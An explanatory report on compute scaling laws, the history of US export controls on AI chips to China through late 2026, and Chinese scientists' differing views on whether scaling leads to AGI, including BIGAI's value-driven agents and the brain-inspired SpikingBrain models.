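# Compute scarcity under US export controls and Chinese views on the scaling route to AGI

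## What is the scaling route, and which chips do US controls restrict?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the chips that train and run the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. The restrictions are based on the view that more computing power produces more capable models, so a country without the best chips falls behind. The same view underlies the scaling route, the strategy of reaching more general AI by increasing the size of models, the data they learn from and the computing power that goes into them. Its supporters expect it to lead eventually to artificial general intelligence (AGI, 通用人工智能 in Chinese), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The restrictions raised the question of how far Chinese laboratories can follow this route with too few chips. They also gave those laboratories more reason to ask an older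 question, whether the route leads to AGI at all.

"Compute" means computing power. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single multiplication or addition, or by the number of chips of a given type.

### Where the compute goes

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, released by the American company OpenAI in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a computer feeds the model text, compares its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. During inference, which comes after training, the parameters stay fixed and the model produces an answer token by token, either for a user or as data for training another model.

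Labs also use a good deal of compute for experiments. Researchers can't work out on paper which design or mix of data will do best, so they test the options on small models before committing to a large one. The published cost of a model often covers only the final training run, and a lab short of chips may have to skip experiments first.

A simple rule gives the size of a training run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the operations. To process one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations for a model with N parameters. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. Training therefore costs about 6N operations per token, and a run over D tokens costs

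C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. For those models, N is the number of active parameters, meaning those that a given token uses. The rule leaves out the computation that grows with the length of the input. Kaplan and his colleagues could ignore it because their texts were only 1,024 tokens long, but it is not negligible for very long inputs.

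Inference requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2N operations per token, a third of what training takes per token. A model that has served three times as many tokens as it was trained on has therefore used as much compute for inference as for training. A popular model can easily pass that point, which is one reason a chip shortage continues after a training run ends.

### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

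A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its training compute. This error, called the "loss", is higher when the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss falls along a power law. With the best use of a compute budget C, the loss is proportional to C^−0.050. It also follows power laws in model size and data, with exponents of 0.076 and 0.095, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered by comparison. Varying the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. The finding about shape was as important for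 the scaling route as the power laws, because if design makes little difference and size makes a predictable one, the obvious way to get a better model is to use more compute. However, the finding covered only variations within one family of networks, so it doesn't show how a quite different design would perform.

The paper also recommended spending most of any extra compute (C) on larger models, with size growing as C^0.73 and data only as C^0.27, but this advice did not last. It seems to conflict with the paper's loss exponents, since the exponent for data is larger than the one for model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so extra parameters partly substitute for extra data.

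Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that parameters and tokens should instead grow in equal proportion. They trained over 400 models to reach this result, which illustrates how researchers use experimental compute. For ten times the compute, the 2020 advice was to use a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times the tokens, while the 2022 advice was to increase each about 3.2 times. Hoffmann and his colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the adjustments to the model as training goes on). The earlier team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to and so made data look less useful.

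They then tested the advice by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an existing one, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the rule above, training Chinchilla took 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

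The 2022 law has the form

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is a floor, the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows. The constants first in print were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph, refitted the formula, and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the design of Chinchilla. The corrected ones imply about 20. Their version is

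L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Under this formula, the error falls only slightly when compute rises tenfold. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739. If the tenfold increase is divided equally between parameters and data, N and D each grow by a factor of the square root of ten, to about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The error is then 1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493 = 1.9211, which is 2.7% lower. The 2020 law, which has no floor, gives a fall of about 11% for the same increase, and under that law halving the error would take about a million times the compute.

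The tenfold increase achieves more than the small fall in total loss suggests. Most of the loss is the floor, and the part that a model can reduce falls by a third. Small differences in loss can also accompany large differences in ability. The same formula puts Gopher's loss at 1.9996, only 1.3% above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. Some of that gain may come from Chinchilla's better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, rather than from its balance of size and data. The scaling laws do not predict how much ability a given fall in loss will bring, and much of the argument over the scaling route depends on that.

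There are other reasons for caution. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, and they saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute budgets than a power law implies. The constants also depend on the data. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, a 2024 scaling study by Bi and colleagues at DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, also found that model size and data should grow roughly together, but that better data favours fewer tokens per parameter.

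### Effective compute

Chinchilla showed that two labs can train models of different quality with the same number of operations. Researchers describe such differences in terms of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the operations, a lab that adopts it doubles its effective compute without buying more chips.

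Training Gopher took about 5 × 10²³ operations. According to the corrected formula, a model with well-balanced size and data could have reached the same loss with about half as many, 2.5 × 10²³.

Chinese authors draw a similar contrast between raw computing power (算力) and compute efficiency (算效), the capability gained per unit of compute. Effective compute is the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, so a lab with a tenth of its rival's chips can match it if its algorithms are ten times as efficient. But if the rival adopts the same algorithms, the tenfold gap returns. Greater efficiency also doesn't remove the need for large amounts of compute, because under the scaling laws a more efficient lab still gains from every additional chip.

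The factor also varies with model size and task. An improvement may give a factor of two for small models and a larger or smaller one for large models, and it may help with mathematics but do little for translation. Any single figure for a lab's efficiency should come with the task and scale used to measure it.

### What the controls measure

Export rules apply to hardware, so they cannot refer to effective compute. The US rules limit properties of a chip, three of which matter most.

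The first is processing speed. The rules express it as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers the chip works on. They include bit length because a chip typically works twice as fast on numbers half as long. The H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

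Chip-to-chip bandwidth is the rate at which processors exchange data. A large model does not fit on one chip, and training spreads it over hundreds or thousands of them. These chips must constantly pass intermediate results to each other, and if the links are slow, they sit idle until the data arrives.

Memory matters in two ways, by its size and by the speed at which the processor can read it. Reading speed counts above all in inference, because the chip has to fetch the active parameters from memory again for each new token of an answer. (Serving many users at once spreads the cost of each reading over all of them.)

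Nvidia designed the H800 and the H20 for China, each to meet the US export limits in force at the time. The H200 is a later version of the H100 with more memory. The table gives Nvidia's figures for the versions that go into large servers.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 989 | 148 | 989 |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | about 15,800 | about 15,800 | about 2,370 | about 15,800 |
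| Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB per second) | 900 | 400 | 900 | 900 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 3,350 | 3,350 | 4,000 | 4,800 |

The H800 matches the H100's processing speed but has less than half its chip-to-chip bandwidth. The H20 has fast links and more memory than the H100, but less than a sixth of its processing speed. At 40% of their rated speed, a plausible figure for a large training run, a thousand H100s would repeat Chinchilla's training in about 17 days, while a thousand H20s would need about 115. For inference, however, the H20 can be faster. A 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter takes up 70 GB. A single H100 can read that from memory at most 48 times a second, which limits it to 48 tokens a second for one user. The H20's limit is 57. A control on processing speed alone therefore restricts training far more than the use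 of a finished model. This difference became more important once models began to write out long reasoning before answering.

### The rules from October 2022 to January 2025

The first restriction came in late August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to China. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department office that writes US export controls, issued general rules covering chips, chipmaking equipment and supplies for Chinese supercomputers. The rules created a new category for chips with both a processing performance of 4,800 or more and a transfer rate to other chips of 600 GB per second or more. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the chip control took effect on 21 October and applied only to China, with a presumption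 of denial, which means the Bureau would normally refuse a licence.

The A100 was almost exactly at both limits. Because the controls covered only chips that exceeded both, Nvidia could design the H800 with the same high processing speed as before but less link bandwidth. For about a year, Chinese companies could lawfully buy this chip, which had more than three times the threshold speed. DeepSeek later trained its V3 and R1 models on it.

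On 17 October 2023 the office closed this gap by dropping the bandwidth condition, in revised rules that took effect on 17 November. A chip was now controlled if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) was at least 5.92. The density test made it harder to evade the limit by linking many small, fast chips. Exporters to China had to at least notify the government about chips in a lower band, which began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 are just under the 2,400 and 3.2 thresholds.

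A separate rule in the October 2023 package added two Chinese designers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List, the US register of restricted foreign organisations, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Factories abroad therefore need a US licence to make chips for these companies with American technology. The package also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they take delivery. The Commerce Department issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that this requirement had been in force since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm.

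On 2 December 2024 the office extended its restrictions on sales to China to cover high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI processors need, and more types of chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List. The memory control applies only to memory sold separately, so the H20, a finished processor with the memory already inside, remained legal. Chinese designers of rival chips, including Huawei with its Ascend line, lost a foreign supply of the memory.

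The most ambitious of the rules, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, was never enforced. Issued in the last days of the Biden administration, it would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Close allies would have received the chips freely and most other countries up to a quota, roughly 50,000 H100s each over three years in the standard case, while China and other countries under US arms embargo would have received none. The framework also restricted the parameters of the most powerful closed models. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 13 January 2025 as its effective date and 15 May as the date from which companies generally had to comply. The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the framework, but it formally remained on the books for another eighteen months.

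### The H20 and the H200, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence because of its memory bandwidth and chip-to-chip bandwidth, even though the chip fell below the published thresholds. Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars of inventory. In July the administration changed its mind, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales in exchange for licences. The government took both steps without publishing a new threshold in the Federal Register, its official journal.

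In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, and this time a rule followed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. It lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, does not qualify for case-by-case review, since a B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

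To qualify, the exporter must certify that sales will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for the United States, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of shipments to customers in the United States. It must also certify that a laboratory headquartered in the United States will test samples of the chips on US soil before export, and that the buyer will screen remote users. Applications that do not meet these terms, or that involve delivery to a Chinese-owned company outside China and Macau, still face a presumption of denial.

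Under case-by-case review, the Commerce Department approved fewer chips than companies requested, though it did not refuse most applications outright. Companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the department approved 879,000, according to a House of Representatives committee release described in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's was 75,000.

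US approval also did not guarantee that chips reached China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, puts Nvidia's licensed sales of this generation to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. In mid-November the company said that it had stopped shipping and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to reduce its dependence on American technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports. US controls alone therefore do not explain the Chinese shortage of late 2026, since some of the missing chips are ones the United States had agreed to sell.

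### The rule on overseas data centres

Earlier rules covered where a chip goes and who owns it, so a Chinese company could still rent time on Nvidia chips in someone else's data centre, for example in Malaysia. Several Chinese labs had come to rely on such rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, restricts them.

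Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is a combined TPP of 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At the values above, that is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, a smaller cluster than the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek reported using to train V3. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work between sites, because the rule adds together the compute of data centres that share resources as a unified whole.

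The requirement also applies if a chip's use changes after delivery. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The office will decide applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show users, saying that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

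To curb smuggling, the rule now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned and the exporter reports the sale. It also gives chip factories fewer ways to show that an advanced processor they make for a foreign designer falls outside the controls. And it finally repeals the diffusion framework, which the office says "has never been enforced".

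Following an executive order, the rule's official text uses "super intelligence" where readers would expect "artificial intelligence". Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule's drafting and direction to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the Commerce Department issued it.

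### The bills before Congress

The controls described so far are regulations, which an administration can reverse by itself, as the history of the H20 shows. Congress is now close to writing some of them into law. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to attach three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

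The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. The Match Act covers chipmaking equipment, which the Dutch company ASML sells. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that all three were in the House's final version of the defence bill, which the newspaper expected to pass within days. A similar measure, the Gain AI Act, had reached the same stage of discussion a year earlier, but Nvidia had it removed with the White House's support.

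## Why do many Chinese scientists doubt the scaling route?

Several of China's best-known AI scientists doubt that scaling alone will lead to AGI, but they disagree about whether it helps at all. The answer affects how much damage export controls on chips can do. If scaling does not help, China loses little by having too few chips. If it is necessary but not sufficient, the shortage hurts, and if it is sufficient, the shortage may decide the outcome.

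Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected many of these scientists' statements in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington.

### Scale as a dead end

Zhu Songchun (also published as Song-Chun Zhu) is the bluntest of the critics. He directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and heads Peking University's AI institute. He compares the achievements of Chinese language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He thinks adding parameters to existing models "cannot achieve general artificial intelligence" because they lack a cognitive architecture (an organised set of components for functions such as goals, memory and planning), reason badly about causes and mathematics, are hard to interpret and may leak data.

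Better models can prove the objection about mathematics wrong because it is empirical, but a model could do well on any test without refuting the objection about architecture, which concerns design.

Zeng Yi leads a brain-inspired AI laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. His team believes that researchers must mirror the structure of the human brain and the mechanisms of evolution to achieve AI that is "truly meaningful and beneficial to humans". That view is compatible with language models becoming very capable without being meaningful in his sense. Li Wu, a neuroscientist at Beijing Normal University, says more directly that going from billions of parameters to hundreds of billions will not produce true intelligence. Harry Shum (Shen Xiangyang), a former executive vice president of Microsoft, says much the same but credits the view to Gary Marcus, an American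 critic of language models.

### Scale with a body or a brain

Other scientists expect larger models to keep improving but think reaching AGI will require something else. Tang Jie is one of them, although he founded Zhipu, one of China's leading language-model companies. In March 2024 he said that the scaling law "still has a long way to go", but that this did not guarantee AGI. He wants models to be embodied, meaning that they perceive and act through a real or simulated body. He also thinks studying the brain could suggest better designs, though a machine need not work the way a brain does.

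Huang Tiejun, the founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, lists three paths to AGI: models trained on large amounts of data, embodied models that learn by trial and error, and emulation of the brain. He wants to combine them. He says language models show "static emergence based on big data", since their abilities come from a fixed collection of text, whereas an embodied system can develop new abilities by interacting with its surroundings. He thinks AGI will need real-time information from several senses.

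Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu, criticizes language models for low computational efficiency, a lack of real understanding of the physical world, and "boundary issues". Hannas and colleagues take the last phrase to mean the division of text into tokens, which is harder in Chinese because it is written without spaces between words. Zhang would combine language models with physical laws and with knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts and the relations between them.

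The most technical proposal comes from Xu Bo, director of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and Mu-ming Poo, a neuroscientist at the academy. In a 2023 article, they pointed out that artificial networks grow by adding "more neurons, layers and connections", while the brain has many types of neuron, selective wiring and specialised modules. They want to improve or replace backpropagation, the procedure that passes a model's error backwards through the network to work out how each parameter should change. It accounts for about two thirds of training compute, so a more efficient substitute could save at most that much. Xu and Poo suggest learning rules from biology, such as strengthening a connection according to the exact timing of the signals on either side of it. Poo told Liberation Daily in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 was clever but no breakthrough on the level of the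 Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Even with such a saving, a lab with more chips could train a larger model. Embodiment may also increase the need for compute, since processing video and simulated worlds takes a lot of it. The scientists in this group still have reason to worry about chips.

### Scale, held back by chips

Liang Wenfeng, who founded the hedge fund High-Flyer and then DeepSeek, is the clearest Chinese example of a believer in scale. In Yu's *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview from the month his new company was named, he said that language models were probably a necessary step towards AGI. He conjectured that human thinking may itself be a process of weaving language in the head, in which case human-like AGI could emerge from a language model. Zhu and Zeng would presumably reject this view of thinking, and that accounts for much of their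 disagreement with Liang.

Liang also said that after OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, it was clear that the field needed a great deal of compute. High-Flyer's first supercomputer, in 2019, had about 1,100 graphics processors, and its second, built in 2021, had about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. Liang said researchers always want more compute, because when a small experiment works, they want to run a larger one. He added that copying a published model takes only a few training runs, while research takes many experiments and comparisons and so needs more chips.

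In a second interview in July 2024, translated by the American newsletter ChinaTalk in *Deepseek*, he estimated that even the best Chinese labs might need twice the compute of the best foreign labs to get the same result, because their model structures and training methods were weaker. Chinese labs might also need twice as much data, which would double the compute again, to four times as much.

This estimate put Chinese labs behind in efficiency, in addition to their shortage of chips. A lab with a tenth of its rival's chips and a quarter of its efficiency has a fortieth of the rival's effective compute. Liang gave the figure as a rough judgement and did not say how he had reached it. DeepSeek was trying to close the gap through efficiency research, and he called new model structures one of the areas of research "needed for scaling up to larger models". When the interviewer asked about finance,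 he said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

Yu also asked Liang whether OpenAI's failure to release GPT-5 by then meant that the scaling law was reaching its limits. Liang was "relatively optimistic", and thought AGI might take two, five or ten years. DeepSeek had bet on mathematics and code, multimodality (models that handle images and sound as well as text) and natural language. Mathematics and code appealed to him because a computer can check the answers, so a model can teach itself, as programs had done with the board game Go. He allowed that AGI might also need to engage with the real human world, a view close to Tang's and Huang's. The main difference is that Huang thinks a better kind of model is what is missing now, while Liang thinks it is more chips.

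### What the CSET study can show

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* supplements its quotations with a search for the same doubts in the research literature. Hannas and colleagues searched a large database of scholarly papers, in Chinese and English, for work since 2021 with mainly Chinese authors that mentioned both general AI and language models. They found 35 papers, and web searches, largely of Chinese institutes' own sites, added 43. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic. From the remaining 63, a subject expert picked out 24 as examples of research on the weaknesses that keep language models from reaching AGI.

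The result is good evidence that serious people hold these doubts. The 24 papers come from almost all the main Chinese institutions in the field, including the AI laboratories of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent. Tang, Zhang, Xu, Zhu and Zeng all contributed to papers in the set, so they have worked on the problems they complain about in public.

The 24 papers cannot show how common the doubts are. They are 38% of those reviewed, but the expert chose them because they fitted the description, and nobody counted the papers whose authors think scaling will suffice. The search terms also favour people who write about AGI over the many engineers who only train models. Zhu is an author of at least six of the 24, so at least a quarter of the examples come from one research programme. Institutes in Beijing account for 76% of the affiliations.

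Researchers can also work on a method's weaknesses without giving up on it. The 24 papers include one on more efficient ways to adapt large models, a survey of how models learn from examples in a prompt, and a 2021 paper on controlling a model's output that Tang wrote with Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi language models. These look like the work of people trying to improve language models. The study also didn't include a matching search of American papers, so it can't establish that Chinese researchers are more sceptical than their American colleagues. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that the Chinese criticisms resemble those made abroad. The safest reading is that many senior scientists in Beijing doubt that scale alone will produce AGI, and that their share of the whole field is unknown.

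### Zhu's programme: small data, big tasks

Zhu describes the usual way of building language models as "big data, small task". The models train on trillions of tokens, and their only task is to predict the next one. He instead wants systems that learn from few examples, as a child does, and handle a wide range of tasks in a physical and social world.

Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, reports a January 2025 interview in which Zhu named three requirements for general AI, shortly before DeepSeek released R1. It must handle an unlimited range of tasks, and it must find tasks for itself by seeing what needs to be done. Its own values must also drive its decisions, unlike in a language model, where data drive them.

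A value-driven agent builds a description of the scene around it, including what people there seem to want. It uses a value function, a rule that scores every possible situation, to rate the present scene and the ones it could bring about. If one of those scores much higher than the present scene, the agent's next task is to bring it about, and it plans and carries out the necessary actions. BIGAI calls its version of this design CUV, for cognition, utility and value.

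In January 2024, the institute presented an example called TongTong (通通), a simulated little girl in a virtual home. The agent's values include a preference for tidiness, so it straightens a crooked picture or wipes up spilled milk without being told to. The institute compared its abilities to those of a three- or four-year-old.

Zhu's group proposed the Tong Test, named after the Chinese word for "general", to measure progress. In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) argue that a test of AGI should take place in a setting where the system has a body and deals with objects and people. A virtual environment generates new tasks without limit, so a system cannot prepare by memorising the answers. The test covers abilities (vision, language, cognition, movement and learning) and values, which rise from elementary concern for oneself through social values to those of a group. Peng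 and colleagues divide the path to AGI into five levels, and Zhu says the scheme was inspired by the tests doctors use to follow an infant's development.

This programme is difficult to compare with current language models because they are not tested on the same tasks. TongTong chooses its own goals, which a chatbot normally doesn't do. Language-model agents can divide a goal into many steps, but a person usually supplies the goal. A language model can write software, translate and answer questions on almost any subject, whereas TongTong's demonstrations come from a simulated household. Language models seem closer to meeting Zhu's requirement of unlimited tasks, at least for text-based tasks.

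The Tong Test doesn't settle the matter, since the people who designed it also build the agent, and their article proposes the test but doesn't compare systems on it. Ben Goertzel, an American researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Mindplex in *The Tong test for AGI* that such tests are useful tools to play with but not definitive measuring devices, because general intelligence isn't precisely defined the way temperature is. The idea of value-driven agents is also incomplete, because someone has to write the value function or find a way for the agent to learn it, and a rule for fairness is much harder to write than one for tidiness.

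### Spiking neural networks and SpikingBrain

Brain-inspired research offers an alternative that researchers can compare with language models on the same tests. In an ordinary neural network each artificial neuron passes on a number, such as 0.73, and the computer multiplies it by a weight. A neuron in a spiking network sends only brief pulses. It adds up its inputs in an internal store, the membrane potential v, and fires when the total reaches a threshold V_th. A common version is

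v(t+1) = λ·v(t) − V_th·s(t) + x(t+1).

Here x is the new input, s is 1 if the neuron has just fired and 0 if it hasn't, and λ is a number below 1 that makes the store leak slowly. This design is attractive because it saves energy. A pulse is either there or not, so the receiving neuron only has to add a weight, which uses less energy than multiplying, and a neuron that receives nothing can stay idle. Brains work in a broadly similar way on about 20 watts.

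Spiking neural networks are hard to train at the size of a language model. The leak and the reset after each pulse make training slow and unstable, and with a fixed threshold some neurons never fire while others fire constantly. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which Xu Bo co-supervised at the Institute of Automation, addresses this by removing the leak and adjusting the threshold to the data. The threshold is the average size of the signals divided by a constant k, and the number of pulses is the signal divided by the threshold, rounded to a whole number.

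Suppose four signals are 0.25, −0.35, 1.0 and 0. Their average size is 0.4, so with k = 2 the threshold is 0.2, and the pulse counts are 1, −2, 5 and 0. The network sends the 5 in binary as 101, which takes two pulses over three time steps instead of five pulses in a row. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1.13 pulses per channel.

An ordinary graphics processor, however, uses no pulses. It works directly with the whole numbers, so the procedure amounts to rounding, which engineers call quantisation and use in many language models. Only special asynchronous chips, which compute only when a pulse arrives, could exploit the pulses, and these chips are not yet widely available.

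The large gains in speed come from a different change. In a standard Transformer, each new token looks back at every earlier one, a step called attention, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. SpikingBrain-7B replaces this in half of its layers with linear attention, which keeps a running summary S of fixed size:

S(t) = S(t−1) + k(t)ᵀv(t), output(t) = q(t)·S(t).

The vectors k, v and q are, roughly, a label for the token, its content and a query used to search the earlier text (k and v here are not the constant and the membrane potential above). The other layers use only the last 4,000 or so tokens. Computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text, and memory use stays constant. But a summary of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long text, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that linear attention is weak at exact recall. They liken the running summary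 to human memory, but linear attention came out of mainstream machine learning, and labs with no interest in the brain use it too.

Pan and colleagues built the SpikingBrain models from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They kept most of its parameters, changed the attention mechanism and trained it further on about 150 billion tokens, which they describe as about 2% of the data that training from scratch would take. But Alibaba had already trained Qwen2.5-7B on 18 trillion tokens, about 120 times as many, so most of SpikingBrain's knowledge comes from the scaling route.

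*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the compute needed for the conversion and restored some exact recall by letting ten of the 36 layers look up earlier tokens directly. The table compares the converted models with their originals on the MMLU exam questions.

| | SpikingBrain-7B | SpikingBrain-76B | SpikingBrain2.0-5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2025 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Original model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
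| Tokens added | about 150 billion | about 160 billion | 14 billion, then fine-tuning |
| Training chips | MetaX C550 | MetaX C550 | Nvidia A100 |
| MMLU after conversion (%) | 65.8 | 73.6 | 69.1 |
| MMLU of the original (%) | 74.2 | 75.3 | 72.5 |

The two figures for Qwen2.5-7B differ because the team used different software for the two comparisons. Conversion lowered performance in every case. Even the 76-billion-parameter model, which uses 12 billion parameters per token, scored slightly below the 7-billion-parameter model it came from. The team measured these results for the 2025 models before switching on the spiking scheme, which lowered scores by about two more points on average.

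The loss is much greater on hard reasoning. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B solved 22 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. The brain-inspired SpikingBrain2.0, which is of similar size, solved 7 after its own reasoning training and 13 after the team trained it further with the Qwen model as its teacher. Pan and colleagues attribute the gap to a shortage of difficult training problems, which may be right. The result also weakens Zhu's objection about mathematics, since a conventional model with only 4 billion parameters solved most of the problems.

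SpikingBrain models are faster than conventional ones on long texts. SpikingBrain-7B produced its first output token 26.5 times as fast as Qwen2.5-7B on an input of a million tokens. The better-known figure of more than 100 times, for four million tokens, is an extrapolation, because the team could not run Qwen2.5-7B at that length. At 128,000 tokens, SpikingBrain-7B was 1.4 to 2.75 times as fast, depending on the software. SpikingBrain2.0 produced its first token 4.5 times as fast as the model it was built from on an input of 512,000 tokens, but generated each later token only 1.12 times as fast. Reasoning models spend most of their time generating tokens, so their gain would be modest.

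The claims about energy are weaker. Pan and colleagues multiplied 1.13 pulses by the published energy use of a small addition and got about 0.034 picojoules per operation. That is 97.7% less than a standard 16-bit multiplication and addition (1.5 picojoules) and 85.2% less than an 8-bit one (0.23 picojoules), but they say the calculation assumes ideal hardware. When they simulated a circuit for SpikingBrain2.0, it used about 47% less power than an 8-bit design. That saving is much smaller than the ideal 85.2%, though the two figures measure different things.

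SpikingBrain does demonstrate training on Chinese hardware. Training for the 2025 models ran on hundreds of C550 processors from MetaX, a Shanghai chip company, for more than two weeks without interruption. In training the 7B model, the chips achieved 23.4% of their theoretical speed, compared with 25.8% for Nvidia's A800 (a version of the A100 made for China) in the same arrangement. The team had to use older versions of some software and more cautious settings. This work is useful to a country short of Nvidia chips, but it depends little on spiking and could also benefit an ordinary language model.

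### Did the chip shortage produce these routes?

The alternatives to scaling predate both the export controls of October 2022 and the letter to Nvidia that August, so the scarcity that followed did not create them. Huang founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2018. In 2019, researchers at Tsinghua University described Tianjic, a chip that runs both spiking and conventional networks, in an article whose title named AGI as the aim. BIGAI was founded in 2020, the same year Zhu and his co-authors called in print for "small data for big tasks". CSET published a study of Chinese brain-inspired AI in September 2020 and one of China's various paths to general AI in July 2022.

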